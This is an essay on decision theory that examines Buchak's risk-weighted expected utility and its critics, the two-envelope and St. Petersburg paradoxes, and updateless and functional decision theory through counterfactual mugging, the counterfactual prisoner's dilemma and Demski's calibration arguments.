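An expected-utility maximiser will say that Rhoda is inconsistent about what ticket 1 is worth. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, answers that the ticket has no fixed worth as part of a gamble. An outcome has a definite value, and so does a whole act, but the contribution of one case depends on properties of the whole act, such as the size of the gap between its best and worst cases. In gamble 2, only ticket 1 prevents a guarantee of at least $1 million. In gamble 4, it is one of 90 tickets that pay nothing. Buchak thinks that assuming each case must make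 the same contribution to both gambles begs the question against her theory.

Buchak's opponents can try to include this difference in their description of the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing when no certain million was on offer. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He gives each outcome a new utility that depends on the gamble it belongs to, and he chooses these utilities so that each gamble's ordinary expected utility equals its original REU.

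For gamble 2, Pettigrew's method gives nothing a value of 0, $1 million a value of 1.09 and $5 million a value of 0.2. Weighted by their probabilities, these add up to 0.9901, as they should, but $5 million now has a lower value than $1 million. Buchak's more serious objection is that even this order depends on where the utility scale starts. The starting point is arbitrary, so lowering all of Rhoda's original utilities by 1 doesn't change her preferences. But the new values are then −1.99, 0 and 0.1, and $5 million again has the highest value. If there is a fact about how Rhoda ranks these outcomes, the new utilities do not represent it. Pettigrew's reconstruction reproduces her choices, but it combines two attitudes that are easier to understand separately.

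Pettigrew also argues that Rhoda misjudges what acts are worth. One bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays 100 if it lands tails. Rhoda values each bet at 25, and an expected-utility maximiser values each at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays nothing. If the error in each valuation is its squared distance from the actual payment, Rhoda's errors add up to 75² + 25², or 6,250, and the other agent's to 50² + 50², or 5,000. Rhoda's valuations are therefore less accurate in both cases.

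Buchak replies that an agent needs to rank acts, not forecast their payoffs. Rhoda also thinks accuracy matters more for bad outcomes than for good ones, so she would not add up the errors in this way. This answers the charge of irrationality, but Buchak accepts that her theory cannot treat the value of an act as an accurate estimate in Pettigrew's sense.

Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, raise a different problem. They argue that REU applies only when the table covers everything the agent cares about, and that the theory then struggles to produce the common preferences. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because a millionaire may still have a wretched life and somebody who wins nothing may have a happy one.

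Adding an unrelated risk to the example can reverse one of Rhoda's preferences. Suppose that a coin toss will make the rest of her life 10 units better or 10 units worse, whichever gamble she takes. Applied to her total utility, the formula gives −4 for gamble 1 and −3.96 for gamble 2, so she now prefers gamble 2. She still prefers gamble 4, by −4.89 to −4.94. Gamble 1 no longer guarantees her a good outcome, so she has less reason to choose it for its safety. Buchak has offered two replies to the general objection, and Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical faults in both. REU therefore explains the common preferences most easily if people think about the lottery separately from the rest of their lives.

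### Briggs's plan that is worse in every case

Briggs criticises agents like Rhoda in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*. Suppose Rhoda is about to choose between gambles 1 and 2. Before she chooses, somebody offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven, and to add a bonus worth 0.005 to whatever she wins.

If Rhoda learns that it is among the first eleven, gamble 1 is certain to pay $1 million and gamble 2 has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million. Leaving out the bonus, gamble 1 is then worth 1 to her and gamble 2 is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will take gamble 2. If she learns that it is one of the other 89, the gambles pay the same. She can therefore foresee that accepting the offer means taking gamble 2 with the bonus, which is worth 0.9951 to her now. Refusing the offer and taking gamble 1 is worth 1, so she refuses.

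| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the offer, take gamble 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept the offer, take gamble 1 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Accept the offer, take gamble 2 | 0.005 | 2.005 | 1.005 |

Rhoda follows the plan in the top row, although the plan below it is better on every ticket. She would give up any bonus worth less than 0.0099 to avoid the news. An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem may also give something up to avoid information, because for that agent looking is a sign that the box is empty. Rhoda avoids the news because she knows it would change her preferences, not because hearing it is a sign of anything.

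Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan is better in every case, but she denies that the better plan is available to an agent who chooses as Rhoda does. Rhoda uses sophisticated choice, meaning that she predicts her later choices and takes them as given. She cannot, at any single moment, both accept the offer and ensure that she will take gamble 1 afterwards. Briggs replies that a plan can be available even if the agent cannot choose all of it at one time. Rhoda can accept the offer and later take gamble 1, so only her own preferences prevent her from carrying out the better plan.

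Buchak answers that this objection combines two views of what an agent is. On one view, a person at different times is like several people, each responsible only for what she can do at that moment. Sophisticated choice makes sense on this view, because the earlier Rhoda can influence the later one but cannot choose for her. On the usual account of games, two people can each act rationally and still reach a result that is worse for both than another they could have reached, and Buchak thinks the same should be true of the two Rhodas.

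On the other view, a single agent exists through time and chooses whole plans. The better plan is then available, but Rhoda should use resolute choice, which means settling on a plan and sticking to it. She accepts the offer, takes gamble 1 whatever she hears, and collects the bonus. Buchak notes that Briggs does not claim resolute agents choose dominated plans.

Briggs's argument works only if Rhoda must treat her later choice as fixed when she decides whether to listen, but can still be criticised for not making that choice differently. Buchak is right that these assumptions are hard to reconcile, but each of Buchak's own answers has a drawback. If people are responsible only for what they do at a single moment, no pattern of choices over time can be irrational in itself, however much they predictably lose by it. If Rhoda is resolute, then after learning that the winning ticket is among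 the first eleven, she must turn down gamble 2, which is now worth 1.65 to her, in favour of gamble 1, which is worth 1. Her only reason is that her plan also covered tickets she now knows have lost, so she has given up separability even though nobody has predicted her policy.

### When Rhoda can consider cases separately

Briggs also complains that Rhoda loses a useful way of simplifying decisions. Suppose someone is considering buying a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping, which may contain an unpleasant additive. An expected-utility maximiser can work out the average values of a cursed yogurt and an uncursed one separately, then combine them. According to Briggs, Rhoda cannot do this, because the value of each case depends on the other.

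Buchak shows that this is only partly true. Depending on the topping, buying a cursed yogurt has a utility of −50, −30 or −45, and buying an uncursed one has a utility of 10, 30 or 15. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so Rhoda can work out each group's contribution separately, as long as the probability of a curse stays fixed. She cannot do this if she divides the cases by whether there is a topping, because the two groups' outcomes are mixed together in the ranking.

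Buchak calls a set of cases contiguous if no case outside it has a utility strictly between those of its best and worst cases. This matters in the Allais choices because, under Savage's principle, Rhoda should consider tickets 1–11 by themselves. In gamble 2, these tickets are not contiguous, because they pay either nothing or $5 million while the other tickets pay $1 million.

Buchak suggests that this limit is reasonable, since it makes more sense to ask first whether the yogurt is cursed than whether it has a topping. But to divide the cases this way, Rhoda must know how their outcomes compare. An expected-utility maximiser can divide them in any convenient way, for example by which facts she can check first.

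### Infinitely many cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and risk aversion among the main challenges to expected utility theory. When value has no upper limit, reasoning by cases can go wrong even for an agent who is indifferent to risk. The standard example is the two-envelope puzzle.

One envelope contains twice as much money as the other. The agent picks one at random and may then switch. She reasons that if her envelope contains *x*, the other contains either 2*x* or *x*/2, with equal probability. Switching is therefore worth

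½ × 2*x* + ½ × *x*/2 = 1.25*x*

This seems to hold for every *x*, so she should switch without looking. But the same argument would have applied if she had picked the other envelope, and once she switched, it would give her equal reason to switch back.

The simplest mistake is to let *x* stand for different sums in the same calculation. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) gives the example of envelopes known to contain $50 and $100. Here *x* is $50 if switching would double the player's money and $100 if it would halve it. She would gain or lose $50 with equal probability, so switching gains her nothing on average.

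Another mistake is to assume that the odds are even whatever amount her envelope contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* notes that if *x* is more than half of all the money in the world, the other envelope cannot contain 2*x*. If there is a largest possible sum, an agent who found it would certainly lose by switching, and that possible loss cancels the gains from switching at smaller amounts.

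The puzzle is harder if there is no largest sum. Following Clark and Shackel (2000), in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, suppose that the envelopes contain $1 and $2, or $2 and $4, or $4 and $8, and so on. Let *p*ₙ be the probability that the smaller sum is $2ⁿ. If her envelope contains $2ⁿ, with *n* at least 1, that is either the larger sum of one pair or the smaller sum of the next. Switching then looks better if

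*p*ₙ₋₁ × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + *p*ₙ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ > (*p*ₙ₋₁ + *p*ₙ) × 2ⁿ

which simplifies to *p*ₙ > ½*p*ₙ₋₁. The philosopher John Broome found probabilities that satisfy this for every *n*. In the usual version, the pairs have probabilities of 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, each two-thirds of the one before. An agent who finds $1 is certain to gain by switching. If she finds any other amount, the other envelope holds half as much with probability 3/5 and twice as much with probability 2/5, so switching is worth 1.1 times what she has.

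The same inequality makes the expectation infinite. Each pair contains twice as much as the one before and is more than half as likely, so it contributes more to the expectation, and the sum of these growing contributions has no limit. If the expectation were finite, the inequality would fail for some pair, and there would be some amount at which switching did not look better.

Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, explains how switching can look better whatever amount the agent holds, but not overall. With Broome's probabilities, the agent has a one in six chance of holding $1 while the other envelope contains $2, which contributes 1/6 to the average gain from switching. The reverse arrangement contributes −1/6. The next two pairs of amounts contribute 2/9 and −2/9, then 8/27 and −8/27.

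| How the agent groups the cases | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the pair of sums | 1/6 − 1/6 = 0 | 2/9 − 2/9 = 0 | 8/27 − 8/27 = 0 |
| By the amount in her envelope | 1/6 | −1/6 + 2/9 = 1/18 | −2/9 + 8/27 = 2/27 |
| By the amount in the other envelope | −1/6 | 1/6 − 2/9 = −1/18 | 2/9 − 8/27 = −2/27 |

All three rows use the same numbers, but the group totals are all zero in one row, all positive in another and all negative in the third. With finitely many cases, regrouping a sum cannot change its total. Here the total gains and total losses are both infinite, so the sum is undefined. In *Paradoxes For Probability*, Norton therefore calls the expectation in this puzzle ill-defined, not just infinite.

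Chalmers concludes that reasoning by cases is not always valid when there are infinitely many cases. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, think the agent's preferences may be at fault instead. They describe Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the average payout, so Lin values the ticket more than any finite sum, even though it can only pay a finite sum.

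A stranger offers Lin $100 and another such ticket, for a separate series of tosses, in exchange for hers. She spends $50 on the journey. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more than $116 to her, so she goes home without trading. She would have done this whatever the stranger's ticket had won, and she would have been $50 better off staying at home. Russell and Isaacs also describe how Lin can lose money if she foresees such changes of mind. She will spend $50 to avoid a meeting at which she would learn what her own ticket had won, because she knows that she would then trade it on terms she now dislikes.

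This is very close to Briggs's argument against Rhoda. Russell and Isaacs propose a Countable Sure-Thing Principle, which extends Savage's rule to infinitely many cases that each have a positive probability. They argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite rule support the extended one about equally well. Lin violates the extended rule. Lin can also give Buchak's replies, either saying that each choice was rational when she made it or resolving to trade whatever she learns. But a critic who rejects those replies from Rhoda needs a further reason to accept them from Lin.

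Lin would avoid the problem if her utilities had an upper limit, because no gamble could then have an infinite expected value. Russell and Isaacs think an upper limit is more than the principle requires. The principle rules out an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, but allows infinite differences in value. Someone choosing between the aquarium, the park and staying at home may think the aquarium infinitely better than the park and still satisfy the principle.

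## The policy view: choices after different observations cannot be made separately

Rhoda could collect her bonus only by treating her decision to listen and her choice of gamble as one plan. Her attitude to risk put her in that position. A predictor can put an agent who is indifferent to risk in the same position by making her payoff after one observation depend on what she would have done after another.

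### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor called Omega never lies and can work out what people would do in situations that never arise. It tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and then asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay after tails. She first hears about the arrangement after the toss.

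Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the coin has already landed tails, so paying now costs her $100 and brings her no benefit at all. Nesov closes off the easy ways of finding one. Omega will never come back, so she cannot hope to win next time. Nor can she console herself with parallel worlds in which another version of her is enjoying the $10,000, because the coin lands tails in nearly all of them.

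CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, but both recommend refusing here. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, so under either theory she gives tails a probability of 1 whatever she does, and refusing simply leaves her $100 better off.

If she had known about the arrangement in advance, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she ever refused to pay Omega. After tails, she would pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000. A follower of CDT would sign, because signing before the toss would cause Omega to predict that she will pay. Committing in advance is therefore worthwhile under each of the theories, and the dispute is about an agent who never had the chance to commit.

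A reader of Nesov's post proposed a more ordinary version. A company sells lottery tickets door to door for $100 each, with a prize of $10,000, and only two tickets remain. The householder is out, so his friend Bob buys one for him, and it loses. Two other readers thought the householder owed Bob the $100, and one of them noted that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But the householder has a friendship to protect, and Bob might have handed over the prize even to somebody who would never have repaid him. Neither is true of Omega, so this case gives only limited support to paying Omega.

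### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

An agent who refuses Omega can say that the $10,000 belongs to an outcome that never happened, and that she cares only about what actually happens. Chris Leong and the LessWrong user cousin_it independently found a problem in which agents who reason this way do badly by their own standard. Leong restates it in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). Omega tosses a coin and, whichever way it lands, tells the agent the result and asks her for $100. Omega then gives her $10,000 if it has predicted that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The next table shows her payoff in the branch she is in.

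| Act in this branch | She would pay in the other branch | She would refuse in the other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $9,900 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 |

Refusing is better by $100 in each column. But if she refuses in both branches she gets nothing, and if she pays in both she gets $9,900, whichever way the coin falls. The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. Here the two players are one person after two different observations. Some critics reply that she cannot treat her act in the other branch as fixed, because she would reason the same way there.

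Leong's refined version replaces the reward with a threat. Omega asks the agent for $1, and does $1 million of damage to her if it predicted that she would have refused had the coin landed the other way. Refusing saves her $1 whatever she would do in the other branch, but an agent who refuses in both branches ends up $999,999 worse off than one who pays in both. Leong made the change because describing the original as a symmetric form of counterfactual mugging had not explained it as well as he had hoped.

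A table of whole policies makes the difference from Nesov's problem easier to see.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay after heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay after tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse in both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) points out that committing to pay gives a better outcome however the coin lands, so paying in both branches dominates refusing in both. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is $10,000 better after heads but $100 worse after tails, so neither policy dominates. The agent has to weigh the cases, as the rescuers did with the miners.

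### Splitting the sum and splitting the choice

The value of a policy still divides into cases. Let *v*(π, *c*) be what the agent receives if she follows policy π and the coin shows *c*. Then

*V*(π) = ½ · *v*(π, heads) + ½ · *v*(π, tails)

In an ordinary problem, her payoff after either heads or tails depends only on what she does after that result. She can then maximise the sum by finding the best act in each branch separately. The businessman can do this if he waits for the election result and nobody has predicted what he will do.

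In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, let *h* be 1 if her policy is to pay after heads and 0 if it is to refuse, and let *t* be the same for tails. Her payoffs are

*v*(π, heads) = $10,000 · *t* − $100 · *h*

*v*(π, tails) = $10,000 · *h* − $100 · *t*

Both acts now appear in both terms. If she chooses *h* to maximise the heads payoff, she sets it to 0, and if she chooses *t* to maximise the tails payoff, she sets that to 0 as well. The result is the policy with the lowest average. Adding the terms before choosing gives

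*V*(π) = $4,950 · *h* + $4,950 · *t*

so she should pay in both branches.

According to this last formula, paying after heads adds $4,950 to the average whatever she would do after tails. She could therefore assess her acts one at a time in this problem, as long as she counted each act's effects in both branches. Paying after heads costs $100 in the heads branch, and all of its benefit comes in the tails branch. If separability held, an agent who has seen heads could ignore the tails branch, and she would then refuse to pay.

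An agent can rank whole policies in a way that satisfies P2 and still reject separability. Savage derived separability from P2, but his derivation assumes that the agent can change what a plan does in one case without changing its outcome in the other cases. Omega makes this impossible. If the agent starts with the policy of paying in both branches and switches to refusing after tails, her tails payoff rises by $100, but her heads payoff falls by $10,000.

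A comment on the post *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes a similar argument for choosing policies. Savage's theorem applies to anything that assigns an outcome to each state, as a policy does. An agent who meets Savage's conditions will therefore act as if she were choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. A table of policies can also include the seller who guessed the businessman's whole policy, which a table of separate acts could not, because the price he sets is part of each policy's outcome.

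Scott Garrabrant, whom Leong quotes, goes further. He thinks expected utility theory is itself a mistake, because every argument for it that he knows relies on the assumption that an agent stops caring about possibilities once an observation has ruled them out. This is not an explicit assumption of Savage's theorem, since the theorem concerns a single ranking made in advance. But Savage motivated the sure-thing principle by asking what the businessman would prefer if he knew who had won. Someone who keeps P2 for policies but rejects separability cannot rely on that story in every problem, and so needs another reason to accept P2.

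### Boxes the agent can see into

The agent's policy does not affect how Omega's coin lands, but in other problems it affects what she observes. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The small one holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind if she saw the large one full. The table assumes that the predictor is infallible.

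| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | What she sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | Take both boxes | A full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take the large box only | Take the large box only | A full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take both boxes | An empty box | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take the large box only | An empty box | $0 |

An agent who sees $1,000,000 in the large box can get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. CDT and EDT recommend this because she already knows what is in the large box. On the policy view she should leave the $1,000, because agents who would take it never see a full box. Taking both boxes after seeing a full one would contradict an infallible prediction, which raises the question of what she is supposing when she considers doing so.

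That question does not arise if the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time. Taking only the large box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Taking both boxes whatever she sees is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Under the best policy she takes both boxes when the large one is empty, because this predictor considers only what she would do on seeing it full. If it had considered what she would do on seeing the large box empty, the best policy would be to leave the $1,000 in that case.

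She cannot compare these policies by splitting the decision into cases according to what she sees. Taking both is better by $1,000 whether the box is full or empty, yet the policy of taking both whatever she sees is worth far less than the other policy. Splitting the decision this way repeats the student's mistake, because the chance of a full box is 99 per cent under one policy and 1 per cent under the other. The sure-thing principle is safe for policies only when the cases have the same probability under every policy, as the results of Omega's coin toss do.

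### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the best-known form of the policy view. According to LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory*, the theory's purpose is to avoid dynamic inconsistency, which means having desires that conflict over time. The page's example is someone who is indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks, but would much rather have $200 in a year and a week than $100 in a year. Her preferences will change as the dates approach, although she learns nothing new. Nesov's agent isn't impatient, but she too will want to abandon a plan she would have approved of earlier.

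Wei Dai set out the original version, later known as UDT 1.0, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being a decision procedure *S* that receives an input *X*, containing everything the agent remembers and observes, and must return an output *Y*. *S* chooses by comparing the consequences of returning each possible output for *X*. One consequence of returning *Y* is that anyone who correctly works out what *S* does with *X* will also arrive at *Y*. Omega does this when it predicts whether the agent would pay after tails.

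Let *E* stand for a complete history of everything the agent cares about, including what happens in both branches. UDT 1.0 chooses the output *Y* that maximises

Σ P(*E* if *S* returns *Y* on input *X*) · *U*(*E*)

where *U*(*E*) is the utility of that history. Suppose that the agent in Nesov's problem begins with $100. If *S* returns "pay" after tails, she ends up with nothing in the tails branch and $10,100 in the heads branch, for an average of $5,050. If it returns "refuse", she keeps $100 in both. The difference is $4,950, as before. The theory is called updateless because seeing tails does not lead the agent to drop the heads branch from this sum. What she sees only determines which input she is choosing an output for.

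Updateless agents can still learn from experience. In an example from Dai, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and receives a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. An agent that updated in the usual way would give the same answers. Each score depends only on the draws that actually happened and the prediction made after them, so in this problem the choices after different observations can be made separately. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues more generally that an updateless agent may decide in advance to let its later acts depend on what it learns. It will decline only if doing so looks harmful from its earlier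 point of view, for instance because others could exploit it.

A small game illustrates a flaw in UDT 1.0. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks her to say "red" or "blue". It pays her $10 if it predicts that she would have named a different colour had the coin landed the other way. The best policies are to say red after heads and blue after tails, or the reverse. But an agent who sees heads and chooses only her output for heads needs to know what she would say after tails. If she thinks she is equally likely to say either colour after tails, red and blue are each worth an expected $5. If she breaks the tie by choosing red, the same reasoning would lead her to choose red after tails, so she would win nothing.

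In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, paying after heads was worth $4,950 to the agent whatever she did after tails, so choosing one output at a time was good enough. In the colour game, the value of each answer depends on the other. An agent who follows UDT 1.0 could win if she happened to have the right beliefs about her own answers, but the theory doesn't ensure that she will.

Dai's revised version of February 2010, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes its rule as follows. Let *f* be a function that assigns an output to every possible input, and let *M*(*f*, *E*) be the probability of the history *E* if the agent adopts *f*. The agent calculates

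EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

for every *f*, and picks one, *f*\*, with the highest value. When she receives the input *X*, she returns *f*\*(*X*). She makes the whole calculation before looking at *X*. In the colour game she compares four policies, finds that two of them win $10 for certain and adopts one of those. She still has to break a tie between the two, but now she can do so once for both branches.

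Both versions assume that the agent can work out what would follow from a given output of her own decision procedure. Dai calls this ability "mathematical intuition" and leaves it as an open problem. Working out what would follow is easy in these examples because their descriptions specify what Omega will do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a closely related theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Agents who follow it also treat a choice as the output of a decision procedure, and ask which output would have the best results, including results that come about because someone has predicted that procedure. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses the transparent boxes to explain the theory's motivation. On the orthodox view, taking both boxes is rational and taking one is irrational, because taking both guarantees $1,000 more. But almost everyone who takes one box leaves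 with $1,000,000, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent who has it, so they conclude that taking one box is rational.

A defender of CDT can accept these figures and reply that the predictor rewards people who are disposed to choose irrationally. The orthodox view is about what to do once the boxes are full or empty, while the comparison of earnings is about what kind of person does better. The philosopher William MacAskill accepts different answers to the two questions. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, he allows that defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

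### Demski's case against two separate questions

Abram Demski rejects this reconciliation in *Coherent Care* (2026). It holds that CDT and EDT evaluate acts while UDT evaluates policies, so the theories answer different questions and need not conflict. Demski thinks this view depends on a faulty idea of what a decision problem is. Philosophers usually describe a decision problem by listing an agent's beliefs and options at a single moment. He wants the description to also explain how an agent following a given theory could come to be in that situation.

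To do this, Demski treats a decision problem as a process that any decision theory can be plugged into. The theory supplies a choice whenever the process needs one, even if a predictor is only imagining the agent, and the process ends in an outcome. One can then check whether the beliefs in the problem's description would be accurate for an agent who follows that theory. When they are, he calls the problem calibrated.

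The smoker who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer fails this check if she follows CDT. She can predict that she and everyone else who follows CDT will smoke, so either the statistics linking smoking to cancer are wrong or they don't apply to people like her. Demski sees little point in criticising a theory for its advice in situations its followers can never be in. David Lewis took the opposite view in 1981, arguing that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't know themselves well. Demski answers that somebody designing an agent would have no reason to build in that ignorance.

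Demski's conclusion depends on which of two precise versions of the requirement is right. The version he calls observation calibration requires an agent's beliefs after an observation to match, on average, what is actually true when that observation occurs. It allows a predictor to imagine an agent looking at a full box that never exists. The stricter version, subjective-state calibration, requires her beliefs to be accurate every time she is asked to choose, including when she exists only in a predictor's imagination. An agent who sees a full box must then allow that it may be imaginary, as Neal's simulated chooser did. Given that uncertainty, even an agent who updates on what she sees can have a reason to take one box.

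Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to allow more problems, though he says he could be persuaded that the two are equally general. If one accepts observation calibration and judges decision theories by their average results, then UDT is the best theory to follow in any calibrated problem, and the agent should pay in counterfactual mugging.

This argument relies largely on judging theories by their average payoffs. Someone who refuses to pay Omega after tails agrees that people who would pay do better on average over heads and tails, but she denies that this average matters once she knows how the coin landed. Demski gives her a reason to describe the problem as a process with two branches, but she can accept that description and still care only about the branch she is in.

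Demski's other argument addresses her more directly. He thinks of an agent as a collection of parts and decisions that share a purpose, like the organs of an animal, and he argues that good advice should not set them against each other. He suggests testing for conflict by asking whether some other set of choices would be better for the agent at one decision and no worse at any other. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent who refuses in both branches fails this test even if she cares only about the branch she is in, because paying in both would give her $9,900 more in each.

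In counterfactual mugging, however, no alternative to refusing is better in one branch without being worse in the other, because paying helps the agent who sees heads but costs the agent who sees tails $100. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse Omega if she wants a good result in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be, though he has not fully worked out this part of his view. On this view, the idea that an agent's choices should not conflict supports paying in Leong's problem but does not require it in Nesov's.

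### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

Demski made a similar distinction in the older *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In an all-upside case, an agent who chooses from an earlier point of view does better in the situation she is actually in. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can simulate the predictor. If she runs the simulation and learns what the predictor has done, she will take both boxes whatever she finds. The predictor can foresee this without knowing the details, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent who settles on one box without running the simulation finds $1,000,000.

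Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, because the benefit of paying belongs to a possible self whom the agent no longer believes in. The claim that paying is worthwhile then depends on how probable that self was to begin with. If the coin had a probability *q* of landing heads, paying is the better policy only if

*q* × $10,000 > (1 − *q*) × $100

which means only if *q* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, no such figure matters to a choice between paying in both branches and refusing in both, because paying gives $9,900 more after either result. The policy is all upside in that sense, although each payment, taken separately, brings its benefit only in the other branch.

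The best policy also depends on other situations the agent might have faced. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a being called No-mega, which gives the agent $10,000 if she is the kind of person who would have refused Omega. Suppose she will meet No-mega with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega will toss its coin. A policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. Once Omega asks her for $100, the agent knows that she has not met No-mega, but an updateless agent still uses the probability she gave to that meeting beforehand.

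An updateless agent therefore needs a prior (a set of probabilities from before her observations) and a way of deciding how early it should be. CDT and EDT need only her current beliefs, including, for CDT, her beliefs about causes. Demski regards this extra requirement as a real drawback of UDT. UDT specifies the best policy for a given prior, but no single policy is best for every prior. A real agent may also face a possibility she had never considered, which her earlier probabilities do not cover. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that agents who form a new prior as they become aware of new possibilities cannot in general both follow the policy that is best in advance and be safe from exploitation.

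One argument for accepting this cost is that an agent who expects to meet Omega tomorrow, and can change her decision procedure today, would choose to become someone who pays. UDT's followers therefore seem to have no reason to abandon it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents who follow any of several versions of UDT would keep their properties over time. But the argument supports paying in bets that were worth accepting by today's probabilities, and does not imply that she should go back to a state of ignorance she left long ago.

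Replacing the coin with a mathematical fact makes it harder to say how far back she should go. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because a large number is prime, and says it would have paid $10,000 if the number had not been. The agent could have calculated this before Omega arrived. If she counts everything she could have worked out, the alternative was never possible and she should refuse. If she ignores too much mathematics, she can no longer work out what Omega would do or what her own policy would bring about. Demski asks how many quick primality tests she should use before she chooses her policy, and finds no clear line between too many and too few.

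## Whether the two branches of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma are linked

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent who would refuse to pay Omega whether the coin lands heads or tails gets nothing, while one who would pay either way gets $9,900. When Leong published the problem in 2019, he concluded that agents should evaluate policies rather than single acts. Because the agent's counterfactual self makes a different observation, he thought their choices were not logically linked. If that other self is selfish, the actual agent cannot persuade her to cooperate. He considered evaluating single acts in general and making an exception for problems like this one, but he thought the exception would be unprincipled.

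A reader objected that the agent can find a selfish reason to pay without considering policies. Suppose the coin lands heads. Omega's prediction of what she would have done after tails is a fact about the branch she is in. If she knows that she would make the same choice after either result, she can infer that Omega predicted whatever she chooses now. She therefore gets $9,900 if she pays and nothing if she refuses, much as in Newcomb's problem.

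The objector therefore thought it consistent to pay in Leong's problem and refuse in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, where paying brings no benefit in the agent's own branch. Leong agreed that his problem does not commit anyone to paying in Nesov's.

The link does not have to be perfect. Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicted she would pay in the other branch, given that she pays in this one, and let *b* be the same probability given that she refuses. Paying is then better if

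*a* × $10,000 − $100 > *b* × $10,000

which means whenever *a* is more than one percentage point above *b*. If the two are 60 and 50 per cent, for example, paying is worth $5,900 and refusing $5,000. An agent who follows EDT compares the acts this way. A follower of CDT uses the same probability for both acts, so she refuses.

### Principle F and the missing premise

Leong still thought his problem refuted a principle behind many people's refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging, which he called Principle F. Under Principle F, any fact an agent knows before she chooses must stay true in every supposition she uses to compare her acts. In counterfactual mugging, this limits her to suppositions in which the coin landed tails, so she refuses to pay.

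Principle F does not determine what she should do in Leong's problem. If she has seen heads, the principle requires the coin to land heads in every supposition, but it does not specify what she would have done after tails. The next table shows two ways of specifying this.

| Act after heads | She holds her choice after tails fixed | Her choice after tails matches |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $9,900 or −$100 | $9,900 |
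| Refuse | $10,000 or $0 | $0 |

Both columns are consistent with Principle F. Refusing is better by $100 in the middle column, as before, but paying is better by $9,900 in the right-hand column. Principle F therefore leads to refusal only with the further premise that her choices in the two branches are independent. Leong acknowledged that he needed this premise.

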